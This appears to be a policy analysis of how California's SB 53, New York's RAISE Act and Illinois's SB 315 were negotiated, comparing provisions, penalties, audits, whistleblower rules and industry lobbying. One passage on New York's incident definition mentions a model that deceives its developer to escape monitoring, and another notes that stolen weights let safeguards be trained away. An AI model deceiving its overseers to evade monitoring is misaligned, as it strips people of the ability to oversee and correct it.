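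SB 53 started with one of the checklist provisions and by mid-July had some version of five. The audits and the $10 million fine came from the committee, so they are weak evidence of what Wiener had planned to ask for.

### What legislators cut, and who wanted it cut

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private whether bills with significant costs should reach the floor. The committee passed it on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and by 5 September legislators had trimmed it again. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, lists 13 recent changes. The table compares the main ones with what CalChamber and its allies had requested in their July letter, which they wrote before the committee added audits.

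| Subject | 8 July | After the 16 July amendments | Enacted text | Trade groups' request in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Annual from 2030 | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same | More flexibility to investigate |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Narrower definition of incidents |
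| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Same | Employees responsible for safety risks | Don't define contractors as employees |
| Maximum penalty | Blank | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million | At least 60 days to correct violations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million for the heavier duties | Base coverage on risk, not company size |
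| Who can change the bill's coverage | Attorney General | Same | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | No unchecked power for the Attorney General |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to the state | Broader confidentiality |

These versions show what changed but not who asked for each change. At a hearing on 11 September, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the advocacy groups sponsoring the bill, said the final round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's staff and others. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group.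 When the newspaper asked who had requested individual edits, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions".

In their July letter, the trade groups objected to the Attorney General's power to decide whom the law covered, and legislators later removed that power. The groups also called the bill's definitions overlapping and confusing, and legislators merged two of them. These changes look like concessions to industry, although the governor's staff may have wanted them too.

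In other cases, the concession doesn't match the public request. The trade groups disliked thresholds based on company size, and the bill ended up with a higher one. They objected to calling contractors employees, but suggested that a new term, "covered person", could protect both. The enacted law leaves contractors out. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers might do by revealing proprietary information. Private lobbying may therefore have achieved more than the trade groups asked for in writing. Nobody has publicly explained who wanted the audits removed.

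The cut in penalties was less drastic than the fall from $10 million to $1 million suggests. The $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly put lives at risk a second time. The maximum for a first such violation was $1 million both before and after the September amendments. For harmless, unknowing violations, such as publishing a report late, the July version allowed a fine of only $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to avoid it by correcting the mistake. The enacted law has a $1 million maximum for all violations and no grace period. A court would probably impose far less for a late report, but the trade groups had some reason to complain that this part of the bill had become harsher.

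Legislators also added a few duties in September. The July version had exempted frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but they now had to publish a short report on each new model. Large developers had to review their safety frameworks every year.

Of the less noticed cuts, the change on stolen model weights probably hurt safety the most. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, explained that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. A report of the theft would be most useful to the state before anyone gets hurt, but the enacted law doesn't require one until someone has been.

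### Company positions and the signing

Anthropic supported the final bill and sent a lobbyist to the September hearing to say so. In its letter, Anthropic described the duties as practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, and said a legal requirement would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's law. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fund to resist AI regulation.

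CalChamber and TechNet thanked Wiener for his work but remained opposed unless legislators amended the bill further. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that industry complaints had moved from liability to paperwork, trade secrets and inconsistent state laws. Lobbyists raised these concerns mostly in Wiener's office, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had campaigned loudly in public.

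The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on 12 September, the Senate agreed the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. He wrote that California was protecting its residents while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards".

### What California gained and gave up

Wiener has called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to USSC's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The checklist largely supports this description.

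| Provision | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on unsafe release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Liability or enforcement before harm | A duty of reasonable care, with most fines only for harm or an imminent threat | No duty of care; fines for breaking the company's own framework or the disclosure rules, even without harm |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | None |
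| Independent audits | Annual from 2026 | None |
| New regulator | Nine-member board | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on the risks | Employees responsible for safety risks |

Four of the eight provisions are missing from SB 53, and the other four are mostly weaker. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General see the parts of safety documents that companies had blacked out for the public, but SB 53 does not.

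SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in two respects. Companies must report the most urgent incidents within 24 hours, rather than 72. The state can also fine a company for breaking its own safety framework before anyone is hurt, which the final SB 1047 mostly ruled out. But each company writes its own framework, and a company with a vague one is hard to fine. The audits that the committee proposed in July would have checked for vagueness.

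### The dispute over whistleblowers

The enacted law disappointed several early supporters. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, focused on the late amendments about who could report what. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told Winshell that the narrower definition threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

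A table in the investigation compares SB 53 with laws for the aviation, car and rail industries, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. The table describes whistleblowers under SB 53 as unprotected until harm occurs, which is too sweeping. Even if no one has been hurt, SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules. Rosenberg complained that employees would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a model would cause, but reasonable cause is a lower standard than proof.

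The investigation's account of who lost protection is better supported. California's general whistleblower law already covers employees who report illegal conduct, whatever their job. The main losers are therefore contractors, and employees outside safety roles who notice something dangerous but legal. An engineer who trains models might see a serious problem before the safety team does, but SB 53 would not protect that engineer for reporting it.

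The newspaper also calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. The fine is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but victims could presumably also sue for damages. The July text expressly preserved people's other legal rights, and the published list of September changes doesn't mention removing them.

Gandhi defended the narrower protections as a balance between public safety and companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets. Wiener said the law was the first he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that broke no law. The newspaper's comparison with other industries shows that such protection is common elsewhere, though it was new for AI companies in California. When a reporter asked Wiener in November whether the law protected employees who spoke up before harm occurred, he said he thought it would be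 "before or after". He seemed unsure about a central provision of the law, so he probably didn't write its final wording. He also said he had no plans to update the law.

### Whether the modest opening won the signature

Supporters of modest openings can point to how little public opposition SB 53 attracted. Companies had no liability rule to campaign against, start-ups had little reason to think the bill would affect them, and Newsom signed it. But most of the duties he accepted weren't in Wiener's opening bill and first appeared in July, after the Senate had voted. The late additions may also have helped Wiener by leaving opponents only about nine weeks to organise against the new text before the final vote, compared with almost seven months for SB 1047.

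Wiener lost some of whatever goodwill his modest opening had won when he expanded the bill in July. The Chamber of Progress wrote that it opposed the bill "based on its recent amendments". It also attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that the July text didn't contain, so even a short and careful bill drew mistaken objections. The Senate vote on SB 53 went from 37–0 to 29–8. The vote on SB 1047 had gone from 32–1 to 30–9, so the two bills ended with almost the same Senate support, although SB 1047 had started as a much stronger bill. The Assembly was clearly more favourable to SB 53, but an election between the two bills had changed its membership.

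SB 1047 may instead have already shifted what industry and the governor would accept. CalChamber and its allies told Wiener that they "greatly appreciate" SB 53's approach compared with SB 1047's. Anthropic said it had considered the earlier bill's lessons before offering its support. This resembles the door-in-the-face effect in Cialdini's experiments, but the trade groups still opposed the smaller bill, so they evidently felt little obligation to Wiener.

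Companies may also have accepted SB 53 because it required little extra work from them. Several of the largest had promised in 2024 to carry out safety testing and adopt safety protocols. Most had also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires safety frameworks but not their full publication. They might have tolerated a similar California law in 2025 even if Wiener had never written SB 1047.

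The argument that SB 1047 changed the outcome is stronger in Newsom's case. Because of that bill, he had to say publicly what kind of law he wanted, and he commissioned the report that both sides later used. A modest bill in 2024 would have given him less reason to do either. But the report's influence was limited, since legislators removed the audits even though it favoured outside assessment.

The two bills also differed in when the governor's staff became involved. In 2025 they negotiated the text before the final votes, as Wiener and his sponsors publicly confirmed, but there is no comparable public evidence for 2024. In the agenda-setter model, knowing what the governor will sign is enough to prevent a veto, whatever the first draft looked like. Wiener might have opened SB 53 with audits and large fines, lost them in the same September talks, and ended up with much the same law. But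 this would have given the opponents of SB 1047 a reason to start campaigning again in January.

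## New York's RAISE Act: a strong bill met by a counter-offer

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 5 March 2025. Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. California's SB 53 was then still a small bill about whistleblowers and public computing. It had grown and become law by December, when Governor Kathy Hochul responded to the RAISE Act by proposing to replace it with a near copy of SB 53. Both sides therefore put their demands in writing, so the final law can be compared with each.

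### What the bill lost before it passed

Bores wrote in a memo that AI companies should have a safety plan, let outsiders review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the bill, went further. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. It required annual independent audits and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who raised concerns, and the state's Attorney General could sue over violations before any harm occurred.

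The bill therefore started with six of the eight provisions on the checklist, leaving out only a shutdown requirement and a new regulator. It also avoided some of SB 1047's early drafting problems. It had no perjury clause, and from the start it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

Legislators amended the bill twice, on 16 May and 9 June, according to Plural Policy. The March version had capped fines at 5 per cent of everything a developer had spent on computing power for its frontier models, or 15 per cent for a repeat violation. The May version capped them at $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The two formulas give the same result for a developer that had spent $200 million, but for one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million. The change therefore mainly helped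 the largest developers.

The June version removed the audits, the whistleblower section, and a clause directing courts to look past corporate structures designed to avoid liability. It also made developers responsible for fewer of the harms that other people cause with their models. The March version required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June version also required that the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's actions were a foreseeable and probable consequence of that conduct, and that better precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

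Bores's office said New York's labour law already covered most or all of what the whistleblower section did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's text doesn't show who wanted the audits removed. The legislature passed the bill on 12 June, three days after cutting the audits, so Bores may have given them up to get the bill passed before the session ended.

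The text that both chambers passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the bar on unsafe release, enforcement before harm, the 72-hour deadline and the large fines. It does not contain the audits or whistleblower rules. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists both among the things that Hochul's later amendments removed, which makes her rewrite look harsher than it was.

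### Signing a bill on condition that it changes

New York governors can ask for changes after a bill has passed. In a procedure called a chapter amendment, the governor signs the bill as it stands, and legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill that rewrites it. These agreements are not legally binding, but MultiState notes that no legislature has dared to break one.

The governor also has a lot of control over the timing. By convention, the legislature holds a controversial bill until the governor asks for it. The governor then has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, or thirty if the legislature is out of session. The RAISE Act would have died if Hochul hadn't acted by the end of the year, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul uses these powers often. She vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 of the 856 bills that passed in 2025,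 according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

In the agenda-setter model, a governor who wanted a law at 3 would veto a bill at 8. In New York, she can use chapter amendments to demand 3 instead, and sponsors who prefer 3 to nothing have a reason to agree. A strong bill is therefore less likely to be vetoed in New York than in California, but also less likely to produce a stronger law than the governor wants.

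### SB 53 as a counter-offer

Hochul sent the legislature a proposal in the second week of December to replace the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. Reporters at two publications saw the text, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) and City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

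Hochul's delay had made this counter-offer possible. When the RAISE Act passed in June, SB 53 contained almost none of the duties that she later copied, because Wiener added most of them in July. If Hochul had called for the bill's delivery in June, she would have had to write her own alternative or negotiate over the sponsors' text.

SB 53 had advantages as a counter-offer because another Democratic governor had signed it and the largest developers were already preparing to comply with it. Julie Samuels, the president of the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that matching laws in the two states would amount to a national standard. But Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes sources who say Tech:NYC had privately preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. If those sources are right, Hochul asked for more than the state's technology lobby did.

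Hochul's reasons are unclear. David Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. But Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. Hochul may have wanted the two states' rules to match, since she later praised the law for creating a "unified benchmark".

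The sponsors had intended SB 53 to be a minimum that New York would build on. A person who had seen Hochul's text told Lapowsky that the message was "take it or leave it". Legislative leaders refused a straight copy of SB 53. They had little to lose, because the companies already had to obey that law in California, and repeating it in New York would mainly have let a second attorney general enforce the same duties. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between the governor's version and a veto.

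This changes the bargaining in the agenda-setter model. If California's law has already moved companies' behaviour to 3, the sponsors gain almost nothing from a New York law at 3. They can reject it and lose little, so the governor has to add something if she wants a law to sign. But a governor who wants exactly 3 is also content with no New York law. The sponsors could therefore hold out for a few improvements on SB 53, but they couldn't expect to get most of their own bill back.

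It is unclear how close Hochul came to vetoing the bill. City & State's sources thought a veto likely if her rewrite was her final offer, and MultiState later wrote that she had "reportedly threatened" one. Her spokesperson didn't directly address the possibility. Before the rewrite appeared, insiders considered a veto unlikely and worried more that the bill would be weakened, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The threat could have been a bluff, which can still win concessions from legislators who aren't sure whether it is real.

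The two sides reached a deal within about ten days, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), listed changes the legislature had agreed to make and ended, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." Legislators introduced the amending bill in January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

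The amendments delayed the law's start to 1 January 2027. The original bill was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after it became law, so on a literal reading the strong version was in force for eight days.

### How the final law compares

The table compares the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), with the three earlier ones. The column for the governor's offer is based on press reports, which don't cover every provision.

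| Provision | Passed bill | SB 53 | Governor's offer | Final law | Final law is closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Governor's offer |
| Bar on unsafe release | Yes | None | None | None | Governor's offer |
| Enforcement before harm | Fines for any violation, including inadequate safeguards; injunctions | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework | Not reported in detail | Fines, on the same grounds as SB 53 | SB 53 |
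| Safety plan | Reasonable protections, with tests described in detail | How the company "approaches" risks | Same as SB 53 | In detail, how it "handles" risks | Between the two sides |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Passed bill |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable only after harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Governor's offer |
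| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Governor's offer |
| New regulator | None | None | Not reported | New office with power to make rules | Neither side; stronger than both laws |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Employees responsible for safety risks | Not reported | None | Passed bill |
| Size of catastrophe | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | Not reported | More than 50 | SB 53 |
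| Audits and shutdown duty | None | None | None | None | No dispute |

Hochul won most of the provisions on which the two sides differed. The sponsors' clearest victory was getting the reporting deadline they had asked for. They won no concession on fines for a first violation, and recovered only $2 million of the $29 million gap on fines for repeat violations. Splitting the difference would have produced a deadline of nine days and fines of $5.5 million for a first violation and $15.5 million for repeat violations. The negotiators instead seem to have settled each provision largely in favour of one side.

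The faster deadline also achieves less than it seems to, because the final law uses SB 53's narrower definition of an incident. If thieves copied a model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, the passed bill would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, or if the case meets another part of the definition, such as the part covering a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a greatly increased risk.

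The new revenue threshold matters most for developers that have raised large sums but earn little. The passed bill would have covered them once they had spent enough on training. It would also have covered companies that use a large model to train a cheaper one with similar abilities, a technique called distillation. Its supporters wanted to cover the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way. The final law omits distilled models and places only lighter duties on developers below the revenue threshold. MultiState still judged that both versions cover the most advanced developers.

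The office is the most surprising result, since the sponsors had never asked for a new regulator. It will sit within the state's Department of Financial Services, receive incident reports and charge large developers for its costs. These developers must also file statements identifying their major owners before operating a frontier model in New York. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reports that Gounardes presented the office as a gain over California. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without another legislative vote, so the law could become stricter. It probably couldn't restore the ban on unsafe releases, though, because its powers concern safety reporting and transparency.

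Hochul's counter-offer was weaker than the passed bill overall, but copying California made the law stricter in places. The final text covers disasters half the size of those in the passed bill. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also requires a public report for each new model, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the passed bill had no equivalent.

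The final law contains four of the eight checklist provisions, as many as the bill the legislature passed, but it drops the bar on unsafe release and adds a regulator. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said the sponsors had shown that California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes's claim is reasonable if speed of reporting, fines and oversight matter most, but New York, unlike California, has no whistleblower protections specific to AI companies.

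Opening strongly probably helped the sponsors keep some of what they won. The 72-hour deadline was in every draft from the first. So was the tripling of fines for repeat violations, although the fines themselves fell by 90 per cent. If Bores had opened with something like SB 53, he would have had to persuade Hochul to add both. But the office appeared only at the end, which suggests that sponsors can also gain from proposing something new in the final talks.

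OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final law. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, still wanted a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". The two companies already had to meet most of the same requirements in California, so supporting the law committed them to little that was new.

### The campaign against Bores

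While Hochul was rewriting the bill, a political group was already attacking its author, Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In November, the group announced that it would target Bores.

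The super PAC's first advertisement appeared in the same week as Hochul's rewrite, more than six months before the primary, and claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. Lapowsky suggested from the timing that the group might also have been trying to influence Hochul. One source who had seen the rewrite said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is only one person's impression, and Hochul demanded changes to many bills that no super PAC opposed. Industry had also lobbied on the bill in more ordinary ways. American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent over $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025.

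Leading the Future called the original bill a "clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership. It says it supports regulation but wants Congress to lead. According to an Associated Press report published by Newsday, the group accepted the modified law but kept attacking Bores, whose views it called extreme. The group also accused him of being bought by Anthropic.

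By the primary on 23 June 2026, the group had spent about $8 million against Bores, and super PACs that favour regulation, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, had spent $19 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 35.0 to 39.1 per cent, according to the count in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

This is hard to read as a victory for opponents of regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and on election night he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. He had also been the favourite, with help from a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg that spent $10 million, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Brad Carson, who runs the committee Public First, said before the vote that his side would "win either way".

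The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now at Encode, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat. But Calvin wanted the attacks to fail, and $19 million of spending in support of Bores would have raised his profile anyway.

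### The money after the primary

By late June, Leading the Future and its allies had spent $22 million on elections across the country, and groups favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million. The voters both sides were trying to influence had other priorities. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

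Meta ran a separate campaign, aimed mostly at state legislatures. It put $65 million into four super PACs that backed politicians of both parties, apparently out of worry about differing state rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. In October 2026 the New York Times revealed that Meta had taken back $25 million, or 38 per cent of the total. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) reports that one group refunded $22 million in July and August, and a second group refunded $3 million in August. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them. Meta may have decided the spending was counterproductive, or that it had more money than it could use.

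Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by the end of October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

In November most of the Republicans the AI super PACs had backed lost, including their biggest general election bet, a candidate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First describing the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First had campaigned for the other side, and candidates win or lose for many reasons besides AI.

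### Whether the bill's strength caused the campaign

Bores blamed the attacks on the strength of his bill, saying that donors had pledged $10 million to stop him because they were afraid after he "passed the strongest AI safety law in the country". Leading the Future's behaviour partly supports his explanation, since the group opposed the original text and accepted the weaker one. If Bores had introduced a copy of SB 53, the group would have had less material for its advertisements.

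But most of the money came after Hochul had removed the provisions the industry disliked most. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, although it accepted the final version of his law. This could be a case of opponents fighting on after a sponsor gives way because they have already paid to organise. The group may also have cared less about this law than about what Bores might do in Congress.

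Leading the Future concentrated on Bores, even though Lasher had co-sponsored the same bill and was running for the same seat. This suggests that a strong bill wasn't enough to provoke an attack. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. That could include a prominent politician who writes a modest bill.

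Kovacevich doubted that the super PAC would have been created without Anthropic's efforts to pass state laws. The group's main public complaint, that states shouldn't each write their own AI rules, applies to weak state laws as well as strong ones. The RAISE Act's strength probably made Bores a more attractive target, but he might have faced a similar campaign if he had become nationally known for a milder bill.

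The attacks on Bores also brought him allies. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million to help him. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation", so by his account he was responding to the campaign against Bores rather than to anything in the bill.

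## Illinois and Utah in 2026: an audit law enacted and a transparency bill stopped

Illinois and Utah fit poorly with the pattern sponsors might see in SB 1047 and SB 53, that strong AI safety bills fail and modest ones pass. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which legislators had cut from the California and New York bills. Earlier that year, a Utah bill without audits stalled after the White House objected.

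Both bills were moderate by the standards of SB 1047. Neither would have banned unsafe releases, imposed a duty of reasonable care or required a way to shut models down. Comparing the two states therefore tests only whether the milder of two moderate bills has the better chance of passing.

### Competing bills in Illinois

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, filed two bills on 3 February 2026. The milder one, SB 3312, followed California's approach. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and a consortium would plan a public computing cluster called ILCompute. The official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) doesn't mention audits. Her other bill, SB 3261, added third-party audits and extended the safety plans to cover protecting children who use chatbots, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261*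 (2026).

A day later Bill Cunningham, another Democrat, filed SB 3444, which would have reduced developers' liability under existing law. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harm from its model unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to either publish both a safety protocol and a transparency report, accept the EU's safety requirements, or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists three kinds of critical harm: death or serious injury to 100 or more people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

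Ordinary liability law requires reasonable care, but under SB 3444 a developer that was merely careless would not have been liable as long as it had published the documents. On the agenda-setter model's scale, where existing law is 0, the liability part of SB 3444 was negative. Bargaining in Illinois therefore started with proposals on both sides of existing law, whereas opponents of the California bills had mostly defended it.

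The two best-known developers backed different bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Anthropic supported a stricter House bill by the Democrat Daniel Didech, according to Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service. Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version, which appears to be SB 3261.

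This split was consistent with the companies' 2024 positions. Anthropic had proposed liability for developers whose weak safety protocols contributed to a catastrophe, nearly the opposite of SB 3444. OpenAI had objected to any state rules for frontier AI. By 2026 two large states had such rules, and a liability shield in a third would have given OpenAI something in return for obeying them.

In May, Edly-Allen switched her support to SB 315, which Capitol News Illinois described as the result of negotiations among the main stakeholders. SB 315 had started in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The new text replaced every word of the original, but the bill kept its place in the legislative queue. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Edly-Allen filed the new text on 11 May, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House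 passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Opponents had 16 days between the first public text and the final vote.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July and describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

### Whether the liability shield affected the bargaining

SB 3444 could have worked as an extreme counter-offer. Companies would ask for immunity, the sponsors of safety bills would refuse, and both sides would settle on something in between. In that case the final law should contain some immunity, or the sponsors should have made another concession to keep it out.

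The text of SB 315 shows little sign of either. The first version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), left all rights and remedies under existing law intact. A week later, the Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) kept that provision and added that the new law would not itself allow private lawsuits. Someone injured by a model could still sue the developer for negligence, but couldn't sue it merely for skipping an audit. SB 3444 would have blocked many of those negligence suits. LegiScan's detailed summary of the final bill lists no liability shield.

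One change does resemble part of SB 3444. The first version of SB 315 let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's. The second version extended this option to the whole law, and OpenAI had asked Newsom for something similar in 2025. But the federal rules must now include independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so the change would help developers only if the federal government required such audits too.

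Sponsors also gave up the child-protection plans in SB 3261, but nobody has publicly linked this to SB 3444. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, attributes the May amendments to requests from the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. OpenAI isn't on that list. Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315 on 27 May, six days after the Senate voted, so the co-sponsorship is not good evidence of a trade.

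The most likely explanation is that the shield failed. Cunningham's bill went to a panel on AI and social media in February and still hadn't had a vote by early April. OpenAI then testified for SB 315 without getting the protection it wanted. OpenAI may have supported SB 315 partly to repair its reputation after the criticism of SB 3444, but it had already endorsed New York's final law, and most of SB 315 repeated duties it had to meet elsewhere.

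### How the audit rules changed

SB 315 required audits from its first version. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must hire an outside body each year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The rules require each developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor can look for gaps between what a company has promised and what it does.

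John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained at a hearing on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. He was nearly right, because the first version required auditors to follow best practices but set no qualifications for them. The table compares that version with the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

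| Subject | First version, 11 May | Enacted text | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2027 | 2028 | Weaker |
| Qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety | Stronger |
| Independence | No detailed rules | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; payment can't depend on the findings | Stronger |
| Access to documents | Unredacted material as necessary | All material reasonably necessary, but the developer may insist on review at its offices and forbid copying | Mixed |
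| Findings | Every instance of non-compliance that the auditor identifies | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations | Weaker |
| Publication | Redacted report, with no deadline | Redacted report and a summary within 30 days | Stronger |
| What the state can see | The full report, except where federal law requires redactions | A report from which the developer may remove trade secrets and security details | Weaker |

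In practice, the delay mainly gave developers a year without audits. The enacted text also postpones the duty to publish a framework until 2028, but California already requires the same companies to publish one.

The change in what the state can see may matter more. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer skipped a safety test, and the report describes the test in enough detail to reveal how the model works. The Attorney General could have asked for that passage under the first version, but the enacted text lets the developer black it out as a trade secret. The developer would have to say what kind of information it removed and why. A developer that abused this power would risk a dispute with the state, but the Attorney General would first have to suspect a problem.

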